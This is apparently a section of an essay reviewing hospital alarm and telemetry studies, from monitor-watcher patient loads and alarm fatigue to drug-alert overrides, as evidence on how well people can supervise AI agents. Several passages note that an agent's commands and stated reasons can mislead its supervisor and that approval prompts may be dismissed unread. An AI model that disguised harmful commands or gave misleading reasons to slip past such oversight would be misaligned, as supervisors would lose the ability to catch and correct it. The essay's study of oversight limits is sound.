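Hospital telemetry is the closest match among these experiments to supervising many agents at once. A patient on telemetry wears a portable monitor that sends their heart trace to a bank of screens. In some hospitals, nurses or technicians called *monitor watchers* watch these screens and call the patient's nurse when something looks wrong. *What Happened on Telemetry?* (Sandau and Funk, 2019) reports a national survey in which 62% of respondents whose hospitals used monitor watchers said the watchers were stationed away from the patients' unit, so they could not look at the patient directly.

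*Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (Segall, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) is a randomized trial of how many patients one person can monitor. The 42 participants, who either monitored patients as their job or nursed on cardiac units, each watched 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. The screens showed heart traces recorded from real patients. As in the real job, participants also documented events and reported them by phone.

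One of the patients was simulated and went into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood, which kills within minutes if untreated. The researchers measured how long each participant took to report it and set a goal of less than 20 seconds. The American Heart Association recommends an electric shock within two minutes of a cardiac arrest, so a report at 20 seconds leaves 100 seconds to bring a defibrillator to the patient and use it.

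Participants took significantly longer to respond to the most critical event, the kind of emergency they were there to catch, as the number of patients increased. Those with 48 patients also missed the 20-second goal significantly more often than any other group. Performance on the rest of the work declined as load increased, including the recognition of less critical events.

Because the experimenters set the number of patients each person watched, the trial is good evidence that watching more patients slows people down, but weaker evidence for any particular limit. Sandau and Funk summarise it as showing that responsibility for more than 40 patients significantly delays the detection of serious heart rhythms. This does not establish that 40 is safe, because response times rose across the range of loads and the trial tested none between 40 and 48.

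A fixed goal can also make a gradual slowdown look like a sudden failure. Suppose typical response times rose by two seconds with every eight additional patients, from 12 seconds with 16 patients to 20 seconds with 48, and that times within each group had a standard deviation of two seconds. Almost nobody with 32 patients would then miss a 20-second goal, but about one person in six would miss it with 40 patients and half would with 48, even though response times had risen steadily. A queue close to its capacity would produce a real surge in delays, and the count of missed goals cannot distinguish that surge from a steady slowdown.

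The groups were also small, about eight people each. Even if all eight people in a group met the goal, as many as 30% of watchers could plausibly miss it at that load. A hospital would need a much larger trial to be confident that fewer than one watcher in twenty would be late.

Actual workloads can be heavier than any that Segall and colleagues tested. Duke University's *Effect of Monitoring System Design on Response Time to Cardiac Arrhythmias*, a registry entry for a later study, gives a range of 16 to 72 patients per watcher. In *Use of Monitor Watchers in Hospitals* (Funk, Ruppel and colleagues, 2016), 68% of respondents reported that monitor watchers worked 12-hour shifts, three times the length of the trial's sessions. Everyone in the trial also encountered a cardiac arrest within four hours, probably while half expecting one, so a watcher who has gone weeks without an arrest may respond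 more slowly.

These experiments don't show how many agents one person can supervise. Someone watching 48 heart traces sees the same kind of signal in each and knows what fibrillation looks like, whereas 48 agents might be doing 48 different jobs, and a harmful command can look just like a harmless one. People can probably supervise far fewer agents than patients, at least when they have to judge the work themselves. The direction of the effect is more likely to apply to agents than its size.

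### After someone notices

The 2015 trial measured how long watchers took to report an emergency, but not how long help took to reach the patient. Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, simulated dangerous heart rhythms in six working units at three hospitals. They timed monitor watchers in 62 simulations and the response on the units in 128. Responses were slower when the nurses felt busier and when the watchers sat away from the unit. The participants' experience made no difference.

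Responses were also faster when watchers went through an intermediary than when they contacted nurses directly. An intermediary may be easier to reach than a nurse who is treating someone else, which could offset the delay from the extra step. The hospitals also differed in other ways, and the researchers say they could not fully separate the effect of each arrangement. Still, sending every alert straight to the person responsible is not necessarily the quickest way to get a response.

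Staff take time to act even when they are on the same unit. *In hospital cardiac arrest* describes 18 mock emergencies on monitored units, in which staff took an average of 76 seconds to respond to a simulated fibrillation (the response latency *r*) and another 93 seconds to deliver a shock (*s*), for a total of 169. The standard deviation of the response times was 114 seconds, larger than the mean, so a few responses must have been very slow. An automatic defibrillator responded in under 8 seconds and delivered its shock after 38. It had an advantage because fibrillation has a recognisable electrical pattern and a standard treatment, and agent misbehaviour seldom has both.

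Competing duties can delay the response even when someone notices a problem promptly, as in a real case that Sandau and Funk describe. A 78-year-old woman was in hospital with a serious infection, and a technician was monitoring her heart from another part of the building. He saw her heart rate falling and phoned the unit several minutes before staff began resuscitation. Her nurse was busy with another patient, so the unit put him on hold. While he waited, he watched the rhythm worsen until her heart stopped. He called again and nobody answered. He wondered whether staff were already treating her or the reading was wrong. By then the nurse had found her without a pulse, and she died after about 20 minutes of attempted resuscitation.

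The technician would have passed a laboratory test of detection, because he noticed the trouble and judged it correctly. But he had no way to treat the patient and nobody else to call. Sandau and Funk recommend a protocol that names a backup, such as a rapid response team, for when the nurse does not answer.

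## How nurses respond to hospital alarms

The most thorough way so far to determine which hospital alarms were real is to film the patient's room and have clinicians judge each alarm from the recording. A team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia has done this in two studies. In both, nurses usually took several minutes to check on a child whose alarm had sounded while they were elsewhere. Their results conflict on whether a run of useless alarms makes a nurse slower to respond to the next one.

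### The first Philadelphia study

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. Half the sessions took place in intensive care, where a nurse typically had one or two patients, and half on a general ward, where a nurse had two to four. Up to six cameras per room covered the monitor, the child, and every door and window through which staff could look in. Research assistants classified the alarms and a physician checked their work. An alarm counted as actionable if it was accurate and led staff to treat the child or consult a colleague at the bedside. It also counted if staff should have done so but missed or misread the alarm.

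By this standard, 12.9% of the alarms about the children's condition were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward. Faulty readings explain only part of these low rates. About three quarters of the alarms in intensive care were accurate, but most of them reported a change that needed no treatment. On the ward, 39% were accurate.

The team then timed 1,185 potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. A quarter of responses took more than 14 minutes in intensive care and more than 22 minutes on the ward. Most alarms also sent a text to the nurse's phone, but the text gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse in another room couldn't tell a brief dip in oxygen from a failing heart.

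Response time ended when the nurse entered the room or looked in through a door or window, for whatever reason. A nurse who ignored every alarm but visited each room every 20 minutes would have a median response time of 10 minutes, almost exactly the ward's figure. The study therefore measured how long a child went unseen after an alarm, which matters a great deal for the child's safety, but not how often the alarm prompted the visit.

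The team looked for alarm fatigue by comparing 647 response times according to how many non-actionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours. The table gives times in minutes.

| Recent non-actionable alarms | Responses timed | Median | 75% answered within | 90% answered within | Modelled time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 2.8 |
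| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 22.5 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 32.0 | 8.5 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 25.0 | 7.7 |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 44.6 | 11.5 |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 63.8 | 15.6 |

The modelled times come from fitting a standard statistical curve to the responses. Between the lowest and highest groups, they tripled in intensive care, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes, and doubled on the ward, from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes. The time by which nurses had answered 90% of alarms also rose, from 18.6 to 32 minutes in intensive care and from 25 to almost 64 minutes on the ward.

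The ward's median response time did not follow this pattern. It was 8.3 minutes when a child had had 80 or more recent alarms, slightly shorter than when there had been fewer than 30. But hour-long waits were far more likely in the group with more alarms, where a quarter of responses took nearly an hour or longer. Getty and colleagues saw a similar split between quick and very late responses in the laboratory.

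The highest groups contain only 27 and 58 alarms, though, and these probably came from just a few children, since the team chose the threshold of 80 to pick out the top 5% of patients. If one monitor alarms 20 times while a nurse spends an hour with someone else, that single absence adds 20 slow responses. The differences between the middle and highest groups could also be due to chance. The difference between fewer than 30 alarms and 30 to 79 is more convincing because it draws on more data.

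Even that contrast may not be an effect of the alarms. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill each child was. They also filmed only during the day on weekdays and, when possible, first approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms. Filming can also change behaviour, although only four of the 36 nurses thought it had made them faster.

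### The second Philadelphia study

Between July 2014 and November 2015, the researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours on one unit. Of the 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or about one in 235. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the median response time, adjusted for other factors, was 10.4 minutes. With more data, the researchers could estimate how response time varied with one circumstance while holding others constant.

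| Circumstance | Response time (minutes) | Comparison (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | 10.4 for other alarms |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | 10.6 with several |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | 8.8 with a year or more |
| Child is on the complex care service | 5.3 | 11.1 if not |
| Child's earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 | 10.7 if not |
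| No family in the room | 6.3 | 11.7 with family present |

Nurses also responded to alarms more slowly with each hour of their shift, according to *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's summary of the research.

The threefold difference between nurses with one patient and nurses with several is in the same direction as the result of the telemetry trial, in which people watching more heart traces took longer to report a cardiac arrest. But hospitals tend to give a nurse a single patient when that patient is very ill, so some of the difference may be due to greater concern for the child rather than more free time.

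Most of the other differences look like sensible judgement. A parent in the room can call for help, and a child who has already needed treatment after an alarm may need it again. The effect of experience is harder to interpret, because experienced nurses may have grown tired of alarms or may be better at recognising harmless ones that a new nurse has to check.

This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time, which conflicts with the main finding of 2015. A lack of alarms is unlikely to be the reason, because the monitors gave about 21 alarms an hour per child, or 43 in two hours, well above the level at which responses had slowed in the first study. More likely, some of the earlier effect came from differences among nurses and among patients that the first study could not adjust for. There could still be a small effect, or one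 that appears only at very high alarm rates.

HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) presented the results as evidence of fatigue that builds up over a long time. Experienced nurses responded more slowly, which fits that account. However, years in the job are a poor measure of fatigue, since nurses also gain skill over that time.

The most encouraging result is that nurses responded faster to the 50 actionable alarms than to alarms in general. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports an average response time of under one minute for actionable alarms, compared with seven minutes for alarms in general. HealthDay gives about a minute for the actionable ones. (The 1.2 minutes in the table is a separate estimate for lethal-rhythm alarms, whether or not the child needed help.) The hospital concluded that its nurses were highly skilled at predicting which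 alarms would be important.

Fifty alarms is a small sample for that conclusion. If the average is a mean, at most one in ten responses could have taken ten minutes or longer, but if it is a median, nearly half could have. Even if nurses had responded to all 50 alarms in time, the true rate of late responses could still be as high as 6%. The definition of an actionable alarm may also make the nurses look faster than they were. If the team reused its 2015 definition, an alarm counted when staff treated the child, and a nurse who arrives within a minute is more likely to find something to treat than one who arrives after the reading has recovered. Reviewers could correct for this only if they recognised missed emergencies on the video. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap between one minute and seven, but they make it less certain that nurses would catch nearly every emergency.

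### Intensive care, newborns and emergency departments

Most other hospital studies report how many alarms staff answered, and their results vary widely. *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit using delays* (Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow, 2009) reports observations from an adult intensive care unit, where staff ignored 41% of alarms. *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009) adds that each room had about six alarms an hour, and that 23% of alarms were effective, meaning that someone acted within five minutes. The remaining 36% also led to no effective action.

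Staff can ignore an alarm without missing a needed intervention. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) lists only 5% of the alarms in Görges and colleagues' study as actionable. Even if staff had ignored every actionable alarm, nearly nine in ten of the alarms they ignored would have required no action. Görges and colleagues proposed a short delay before alarms sound, so that brief changes would not trigger them.

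Across the 24 observational studies that Paine and colleagues reviewed, the share of alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1% to 36%. In one study of an adult ward, nurses responded to 47% of alarms. In an intensive care study, staff responded to 93%, half of them within ten seconds. On another ward, 41% of the alarms in the most urgent category got no response within a minute. The studies defined a response differently, and all but one covered only one hospital, so these figures don't give a typical response rate.

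*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) reports on ten newborns in private intensive care rooms at a Dutch hospital. Over 2,369 hours, the equipment raised 5,967 critical alarms, the most serious kind, which also went to the nurses' handheld devices. A camera facing the door took a picture every five seconds, and the researchers counted a response if a nurse entered within 90 seconds of the alarm. A nurse was already in the room for about a third of the alarms. When no nurse was there, one entered within 90 seconds for only 26% of alarms.

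The study's median response time of 55 seconds is based only on responses within 90 seconds. Roughly three quarters of alarms had no response in that time, so the median for all alarms from rooms without a nurse must be longer than 90 seconds.

In most cases the alarm stopped long before anyone could have arrived. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less, and half of the slow-heartbeat alarms lasted six seconds or less. The odds that a nurse responded rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. The odds were also 47% higher for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and nurses responded faster to unstable infants than to chronically ill ones. In a survey of 56 nurses on the unit, most said they looked at their handheld device and considered the infant's background before deciding whether to go.

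Some delays may still have been too long. Joshi and colleagues cite research linking low-oxygen episodes of more than 60 seconds in very premature babies to later death and disability. The monitor waited ten seconds before raising a low-oxygen alarm. If the nurse then took 55 seconds to reach the room, a typical time among the faster responses, the baby's oxygen had been low for 65 seconds (*d* + *r* in the earlier inequality) before treatment could begin.

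The way researchers measure responses to alarms can make very similar care look much safer. The same group had previously judged monitoring in a neonatal unit with private rooms to be safe, because few alarms continued for 45 seconds without a nurse silencing or pausing them. Under that measure, an alarm that ends on its own needs no response, whereas the 2017 study counted every alarm that brought no nurse to the room. For agents, the equivalent choice is whether to count every unanswered alert as a failure or only those where the problem persisted.

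In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed the largest recent data set, 396,011 alarms from two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Of these, 85% were technical alarms about problems such as loose electrodes. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe clinical alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. A quarter of the less severe alarms went unconfirmed for more than 14 minutes.

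Staff also slowed down more on less severe alarms when alarms were frequent. For every 100 additional alarms an hour, the median confirmation time rose by about 21 seconds for less severe alarms and by less than one second for severe ones. The difference is smaller as a proportion of the usual time, with increases of 16% for less severe alarms and 7% for severe ones. So staff kept responding quickly to severe alarms under the extra load, though perhaps not quite as quickly as before.

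Confirming an alarm, like acknowledging an on-call alert, doesn't prove that anyone has looked into the problem. A severe alarm stays active until someone confirms it at the bedside, so staff have a reason to press the button even if they think the alarm is false. Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were real. In interviews, nearly all staff said that the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. But one physician said that when the nurse was away, the assistant nurse and the physician could each assume that the beeping was someone else's problem.

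### Warnings about drug orders

Hospitals also use something close to an approval prompt. When a clinician orders a drug electronically, software can warn that the drug may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. Many of these warnings interrupt the order until the clinician responds. Clinicians override a warning when they dismiss it and continue with the order.

The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which reviewers later judged clinically insignificant. A clinician who dismissed every alert would usually have been right, but would have dismissed about four significant ones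 per admission.

A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of how well people decide, just as the high approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts does not show whether users read them. To judge the decisions, reviewers have to examine the overrides themselves, as they did in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014). Clinicians in that study overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts, and reviewers judged an average of 53% of a sample of the overrides to be appropriate. These figures suggest that clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts.

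The average hides large differences between types of alert. Reviewers considered 92% of overrides appropriate when the warning was about an allergy, but only 12% when it was about a dose or drug for someone with poor kidney function. Yet clinicians overrode the two kinds of alert at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%. If they had been telling good warnings from bad ones, they should have accepted far more of the kidney warnings. This is some of the clearest evidence that people can dismiss useful alerts along with useless ones. However, it comes from outpatient care, and reviewers with time to study a chart may be stricter than a clinician with a patient waiting.

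*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that clinicians can start to override alerts automatically and miss the true warnings among the false ones. But a more selective system can keep their attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some of these drugs. Clinicians accepted 63% of them, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of the steady fall that habituation might produce.

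Those clinicians also seem to have considered the patient's history. They overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and about 4% of the rest. It is reasonable to doubt a warning when the patient has taken such a painkiller without trouble, though the drug could still harm them.

How forcefully the software presents a warning also matters. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a hospital's system intercepted 97% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. The hospital assigned different problems to different levels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of presentation. A mandatory alert may also be harder to dismiss, in which case the 97% would be due more to the software than to anyone's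 attention. Still, more than 50,000 reminders took up space on clinicians' screens and changed almost nothing.

### How common alarm fatigue is

In recent surveys, nurses widely report alarm fatigue, but the questionnaires measure more than slow responses. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a Munich hospital in early 2024. Their average fatigue score was 49%, where 100% is the most severe. Two thirds agreed alarms were too frequent on their ward, and only 31% said the staff responsible dealt with alarms quickly and appropriately.

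The score combines nine questions, including whether alarms cause symptoms such as headaches and whether the ward regularly updates its instructions for handling alarms. A nurse could therefore get a higher fatigue score because the ward's instructions were out of date. Experience made no significant difference to the score, but only six of the nurses in that comparison had a year's experience or less. Experienced staff reported more fatigue in some of the studies reviewed by Michels and colleagues and less in others. The Philadelphia finding on experience concerned speed rather than fatigue, so these results don't contradict it.

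*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. This finding is about behaviour, and nurses might silence the same alarms even when fully alert if they had good reason to think them false.

*Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) describes alarm fatigue as an overload of working memory, the limited information a person can keep in mind at once. It cites an intensive care study with an average of about 152 alarms per bed per day, or one every nine and a half minutes. On this view, nurses may still care about alarms and trust them but have too many things to handle at once. A nurse with the same tasks but more support might respond well.

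### Fatigue or sensible triage

In *Crying Wolf*, an editorial on the first Philadelphia study, Landrigan interprets slow responses as desensitisation, meaning that repeated harmless alarms lead nurses to take all alarms less seriously, including real ones. He recalls that before a 1987 train collision near Baltimore, the crew of a freight train had taped over an annoying warning signal. The opposing view is that nurses perform a kind of triage, dealing first with whatever seems most urgent and leaving likely false alarms until last. Bonafide and his team leaned towards this view after their second study. As Healio reports, they proposed that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to signal a threat to life.

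The 2015 results support desensitisation, because responses slowed as useless alarms accumulated. Another study in the review by Paine and colleagues offers weaker support. Nurses on an adult ward took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to respond to those with the fewest. The growing delay over a shift in the second Philadelphia study could reflect tiredness from alarms, or general tiredness from twelve hours of nursing.

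The best evidence that nurses triage alarms is that they responded quickly to actionable and lethal-rhythm alarms. If they had stopped reacting to alarms in general, they should have responded slowly to these too. Two other findings also support this. The Dutch nurses took into account how long an alarm lasted and how ill the infant was, and on the adult ward, exposure to false alarms was not associated with response time. The evidence from drug warnings is mixed. Clinicians made good use of a patient's history in one study, but in another they overrode two very different kinds of warning equally often.

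Much of the evidence fits both accounts, because an alarm that needs no action can tire a nurse and also provide information about the patient. Suppose a nurse thinks a new patient's alarms are equally likely to be actionable 5% of the time or 0.5% of the time. At first, the chance that the next alarm is actionable is 2.75%. After 80 alarms that all needed no action, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to about 0.6%. Even a nurse who never tired would then have good reason to give that patient's alarms lower priority. The 2015 study counted previous alarms from the same child, so the slower responses it found could come from this kind of learning.

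The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a nurse's absence can lead to many alarms as well as result from them. If a sensor slips and nobody fixes it, the monitor keeps alarming. A nurse busy with an emergency next door will leave many alarms unanswered and respond slowly to the next one, without being desensitised or having judged that alarm unimportant.

Alarms from other patients would provide a better test. A nurse learns little about one child from other patients' alarms, so if those alarms slowed the nurse's response to that child, learning about the child could not explain the delay. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of fatigue from that of the time nurses spend on those alarms. An experiment could do this by randomly varying how many harmless alarms nurses hear, keeping their other work the same, and then staging the same emergency for every nurse. Slower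 responses after more harmless alarms would be evidence of desensitisation.

Sensible triage can also fail because it depends on cues, and nurses will be slower to respond to a real emergency that looks like the patient's usual false alarm. Nurses have many cues besides the monitor. They know the diagnosis, they may have examined the child an hour earlier, and a parent may be at the bedside. A person supervising an AI agent often has only the text of a command and the agent's stated reason for running it, which can be misleading. Even if nurses respond to actionable alarms as quickly as they seem to, people who supervise agents may not be able to match them.

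## Which changes to hospital alarms improved response

In 2014 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made alarm safety a national goal. It had already warned about 80 alarm-related deaths between January 2009 and June 2012, according to Medical Xpress' *Boston Medical Center alleviates alarm fatigue by decreasing noise* (2014). Many hospitals have since made their wards quieter, but far fewer have checked whether staff then reached patients sooner or more often. Among those that checked, the clearest gains came from putting alarms where staff would see them and from a machine that acts without waiting for staff.

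Fewer false alarms could speed up response, because nurses would waste less time on them and have more reason to believe the rest. But if nurses already ignore most harmless alarms, removing those may reduce noise without getting nurses to emergencies any sooner. Some changes also remove useful alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine recent intensive care studies, few of which measured what happened to patients. It also cites a meta-analysis in which alarm programmes had only a small overall effect even on the number of alarms.

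### Waiting before the alarm sounds

In the adult intensive care unit that Görges and colleagues observed, half of all alarms lasted 17 seconds or less, and 34% stopped by themselves with no staff in the room. Most of these would never sound if the monitor waited briefly first. According to Pierson, Görges and colleagues calculated from the recorded durations that a 14-second delay would remove 51% of the alarms that brought nobody to the room or led to no action, and a 19-second delay would remove 67%. The 19-second delay alone would cut these alarms from 934 to about 308, and adding software that recognised routine care, such as washing a patient, would cut them to 274.

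Nobody switched the delay on, so these figures predict less noise and leave open whether nurses would have answered the remaining alarms faster.

The monitor would also wait in a real emergency, adding 19 seconds to *d*, the time between the first sign of trouble and the alert. Survival from ventricular fibrillation falls by roughly 7% to 10% for every minute before the shock, according to *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* (Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias, 2004). At that rate, a 19-second delay would lead to two or three more deaths in every hundred such arrests. Pierson suggests that the monitor could sound at once when the heart or breathing stops and delay only other alarms.

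For those other alarms, total response time would fall despite the delay if the quieter ward made nurses more than 19 seconds faster. In the first Philadelphia study, the median response time in intensive care was 3.3 minutes, so nurses would need to cut it by about 10%, which seems achievable. But in the second study, nurses reached children with actionable alarms in about a minute on average, so they would need to cut that time by about a third.

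### Moving the limits

Staff can also reduce alarms by changing the readings that trigger them. The best evidence on the risk of doing so comes from a randomized trial that Paine and colleagues describe, in a recovery room where patients wake up after surgery. The oxygen alarm sounded below the standard limit of 90% for some patients and below 85% for others. The lower limit produced 61% fewer alarms, but 6% of the patients with that limit had low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% of those with the standard one. With the standard limit, some alarms between 85% and 90% presumably prompted staff to act before the level fell further.

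The researchers also calculated that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms in the same trial as the lower limit. But the delay could have postponed the detection of sudden, severe falls in oxygen.

Wide alarm limits can be useful when the alternative is not to monitor a patient at all. Paine and colleagues describe a hospital ward that began monitoring every patient's oxygen, with wide limits and delays that kept alarms down to about four per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. This is one of the few studies to report better outcomes for patients, and it used other wards for comparison. But the benefit probably came from the extra monitoring, so the study doesn't show that reducing alarms from existing monitors would help.

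In one of the best-known projects, staff on a cardiology unit at Boston Medical Center raised the alarms for a fast or slow heartbeat from "warning" to "crisis", a level that requires someone to act immediately. Nurses also adjusted the limits to suit each patient. Having to attend to every alarm gives nurses a good reason to correct badly set limits, which can help offset any noise added by more urgent alarms. ECRI's *HD Achievement Award Boston Medical* reports that nurses can now change a limit with only a second nurse's agreement, without waiting for a doctor's order.

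Audible alarms fell by 89% in the six-week pilot. When the hospital extended the changes to its other telemetry units, alarms fell by 60% across the hospital. Staff later found that one fast heartbeat could set off two crisis alarms. Removing the duplicate cut crisis alarms by another 41%, and this kind of change should carry little risk because the other alarm still sounds.

The Boston evidence on response is much weaker. Patients gave the staff better ratings for promptness, but those ratings cover things like answering a call button, not how fast staff respond to a monitor. Nobody filed an incident report about cardiac monitoring during the pilot, but it lasted only six weeks on one unit, and staff can't report an alarm they don't know they missed.

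Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, report a similar project in a 20-bed intensive care unit. The hospital retrained the nurses and changed 17 alarm settings, which included switching off ten kinds of alarm and making the most urgent alarms louder and the less urgent ones quieter. Alarms fell by a third, but the nurses' opinions of them hardly changed. Of the 24 nurses who completed surveys before and after the project, no more than six changed their answer to any question, and half still wanted more training on the monitors.

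Software can also suggest new alarm limits. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) evaluated a program that offers to change a limit when a nurse silences the same kind of alarm five times in 30 minutes, or when the patient has spent more than 20% of that time outside the limit. The alarms it covered fell by about one per bed every five or six hours, but oxygen alarms did not fall. In a survey afterwards, fewer nurses reported coming across an important alarm that someone had ignored. This is encouraging, but it relies on nurses' memories, and some of the authors worked for the manufacturer.

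The table compares these three projects with one on a children's ward, which Paine and colleagues also describe. That ward combined several changes, including fresh electrodes every day.

| Change | Alarms before | Alarms after | Evidence on response or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis alarms and individual limits, Boston | 12,546 a day | 1,424 a day | Patients' ratings of staff; no incident reports |
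| New default settings and training | 88 per patient per day | 59 per patient per day | Nurses' opinions, little changed |
| Software that suggests limits | 3.8 per bed per hour | 3.6 per bed per hour | Fewer nurses recalled an ignored alarm |
| Several changes on a children's ward | 180 per patient per day | 40 per patient per day | No missed sudden deteriorations |

None of the four reported how fast staff responded.

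Better electrodes and wires can reduce false alarms without changing a limit or adding a delay. Paine and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which disposable wires produced 29% fewer alarms about lost or failed connections than reusable ones, and a before-and-after study in which changing electrodes daily cut alarms by 46%. These changes should not make the monitor slower or less likely to detect a real problem. But here too, the evidence shows only that there were fewer alarms, not that staff responded better.

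### Training and reminders

A few studies of training did measure response. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, observed an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after introducing a manual on alarms. Nurses learned to use it in six four-hour workshops, which covered tasks such as preparing the skin for electrodes and adjusting alarm limits. The share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

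The counts behind these percentages are less encouraging.

| In 100 hours of observation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 694 | 522 |
| False alarms | 552 | 255 |
| True alarms, including technical ones | 142 | 267 |
| Alarms with an effective response | 270 | 245 |
| Alarms answered by a nurse | 299 | 324 |
| Alarms answered by other staff | 97 | 23 |
| Alarms nobody answered | 298 | 175 |

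Staff gave 25 fewer effective responses after the training, and the percentage of alarms that received one rose only because total alarms fell faster. True alarms nearly doubled over the same period, so one might have expected more effective responses. Nurses answered slightly more alarms than before, but other staff answered far fewer. Patients may also have been sicker in the second period, and the study had no comparison unit to help separate that from the effect of the manual. The study is decent evidence that training can reduce false alarms, but it hardly shows that staff became more responsive.

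The evidence for reminders is more direct. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) tested a laminated card placed under each monitor in an Istanbul intensive care unit for 15 days. The card listed checks on the monitor and its settings and explained the types of alarm. Average response times fell from 43 to 35 seconds for low-priority alarms, from 36 to 30 for medium-priority ones and from 13 to 10 for critical ones. In three comparison units without the card, response times for low- and medium-priority alarms barely changed.

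However, this design can't separate the effect of the card from other differences between one unit and the other three. Response times came from one 24-hour observation before the trial and one after, and the nurses knew about the observations. No critical alarms sounded in the comparison units, so the fall from 13 to 10 seconds can't be compared with any change there.

Some of the comparison figures are also suspiciously stable. For medium-priority alarms, the average response time was 56.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 24.6, both before and after. The average number of repeated alarms was 18.19 both times, and its standard deviation was also unchanged. Two separate days on busy wards would rarely match so closely, which casts doubt on whether the second set of figures comes from new measurements.

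Even if the card did speed up the nurses, 15 days is too short to know whether they would stop noticing it, as people do with computer warnings that never change.

### A randomized test of safety huddles

Most of these projects compared the same ward before and after a change, so anything else that changed could have affected the result. Bonafide, Localio and colleagues ran a more rigorous test at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia between June 2015 and May 2016 (*Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*). They paired eight wards by similarity and tossed a coin to decide which ward in each pair would get the new procedure.

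The wards already held a daily safety huddle, a short meeting of nurses and doctors about risks to patients. On the four chosen wards, staff also used the huddle to discuss up to four children who had set off the most alarms in the previous four hours. A printed sheet listed each child's alarms and current settings. Staff agreed on a change in 62% of the discussions and almost always carried it out. The most common change was to stop monitoring a child who no longer needed it.

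Alarms fell by 135 per day for the children discussed in the huddles. But they also fell by 38 per day for other children who had set off many alarms and were not discussed. The researchers had picked both groups when their alarms were frequent, and alarms tend to fall from a peak anyway as children recover or someone fixes a loose sensor, an effect called *regression to the mean*. More than a quarter of the fall among the discussed children would probably have happened without the huddles, but a study that followed only those children would have credited the huddles with all of it.

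The remaining difference, 97 alarms per child per day, is still large and close to the 116 found in an earlier, non-randomized study in intensive care. The 97-alarm difference is somewhat less reliable than the ward-level result because wards were randomly assigned to hold the discussions, but staff chose which children to discuss.

Across whole wards, the huddles made almost no difference to the number of alarms. Alarms rose slightly on both sets of wards, by six per patient per day with the huddles and eight without. The difference of two could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could be anything from seven fewer alarms to six more.

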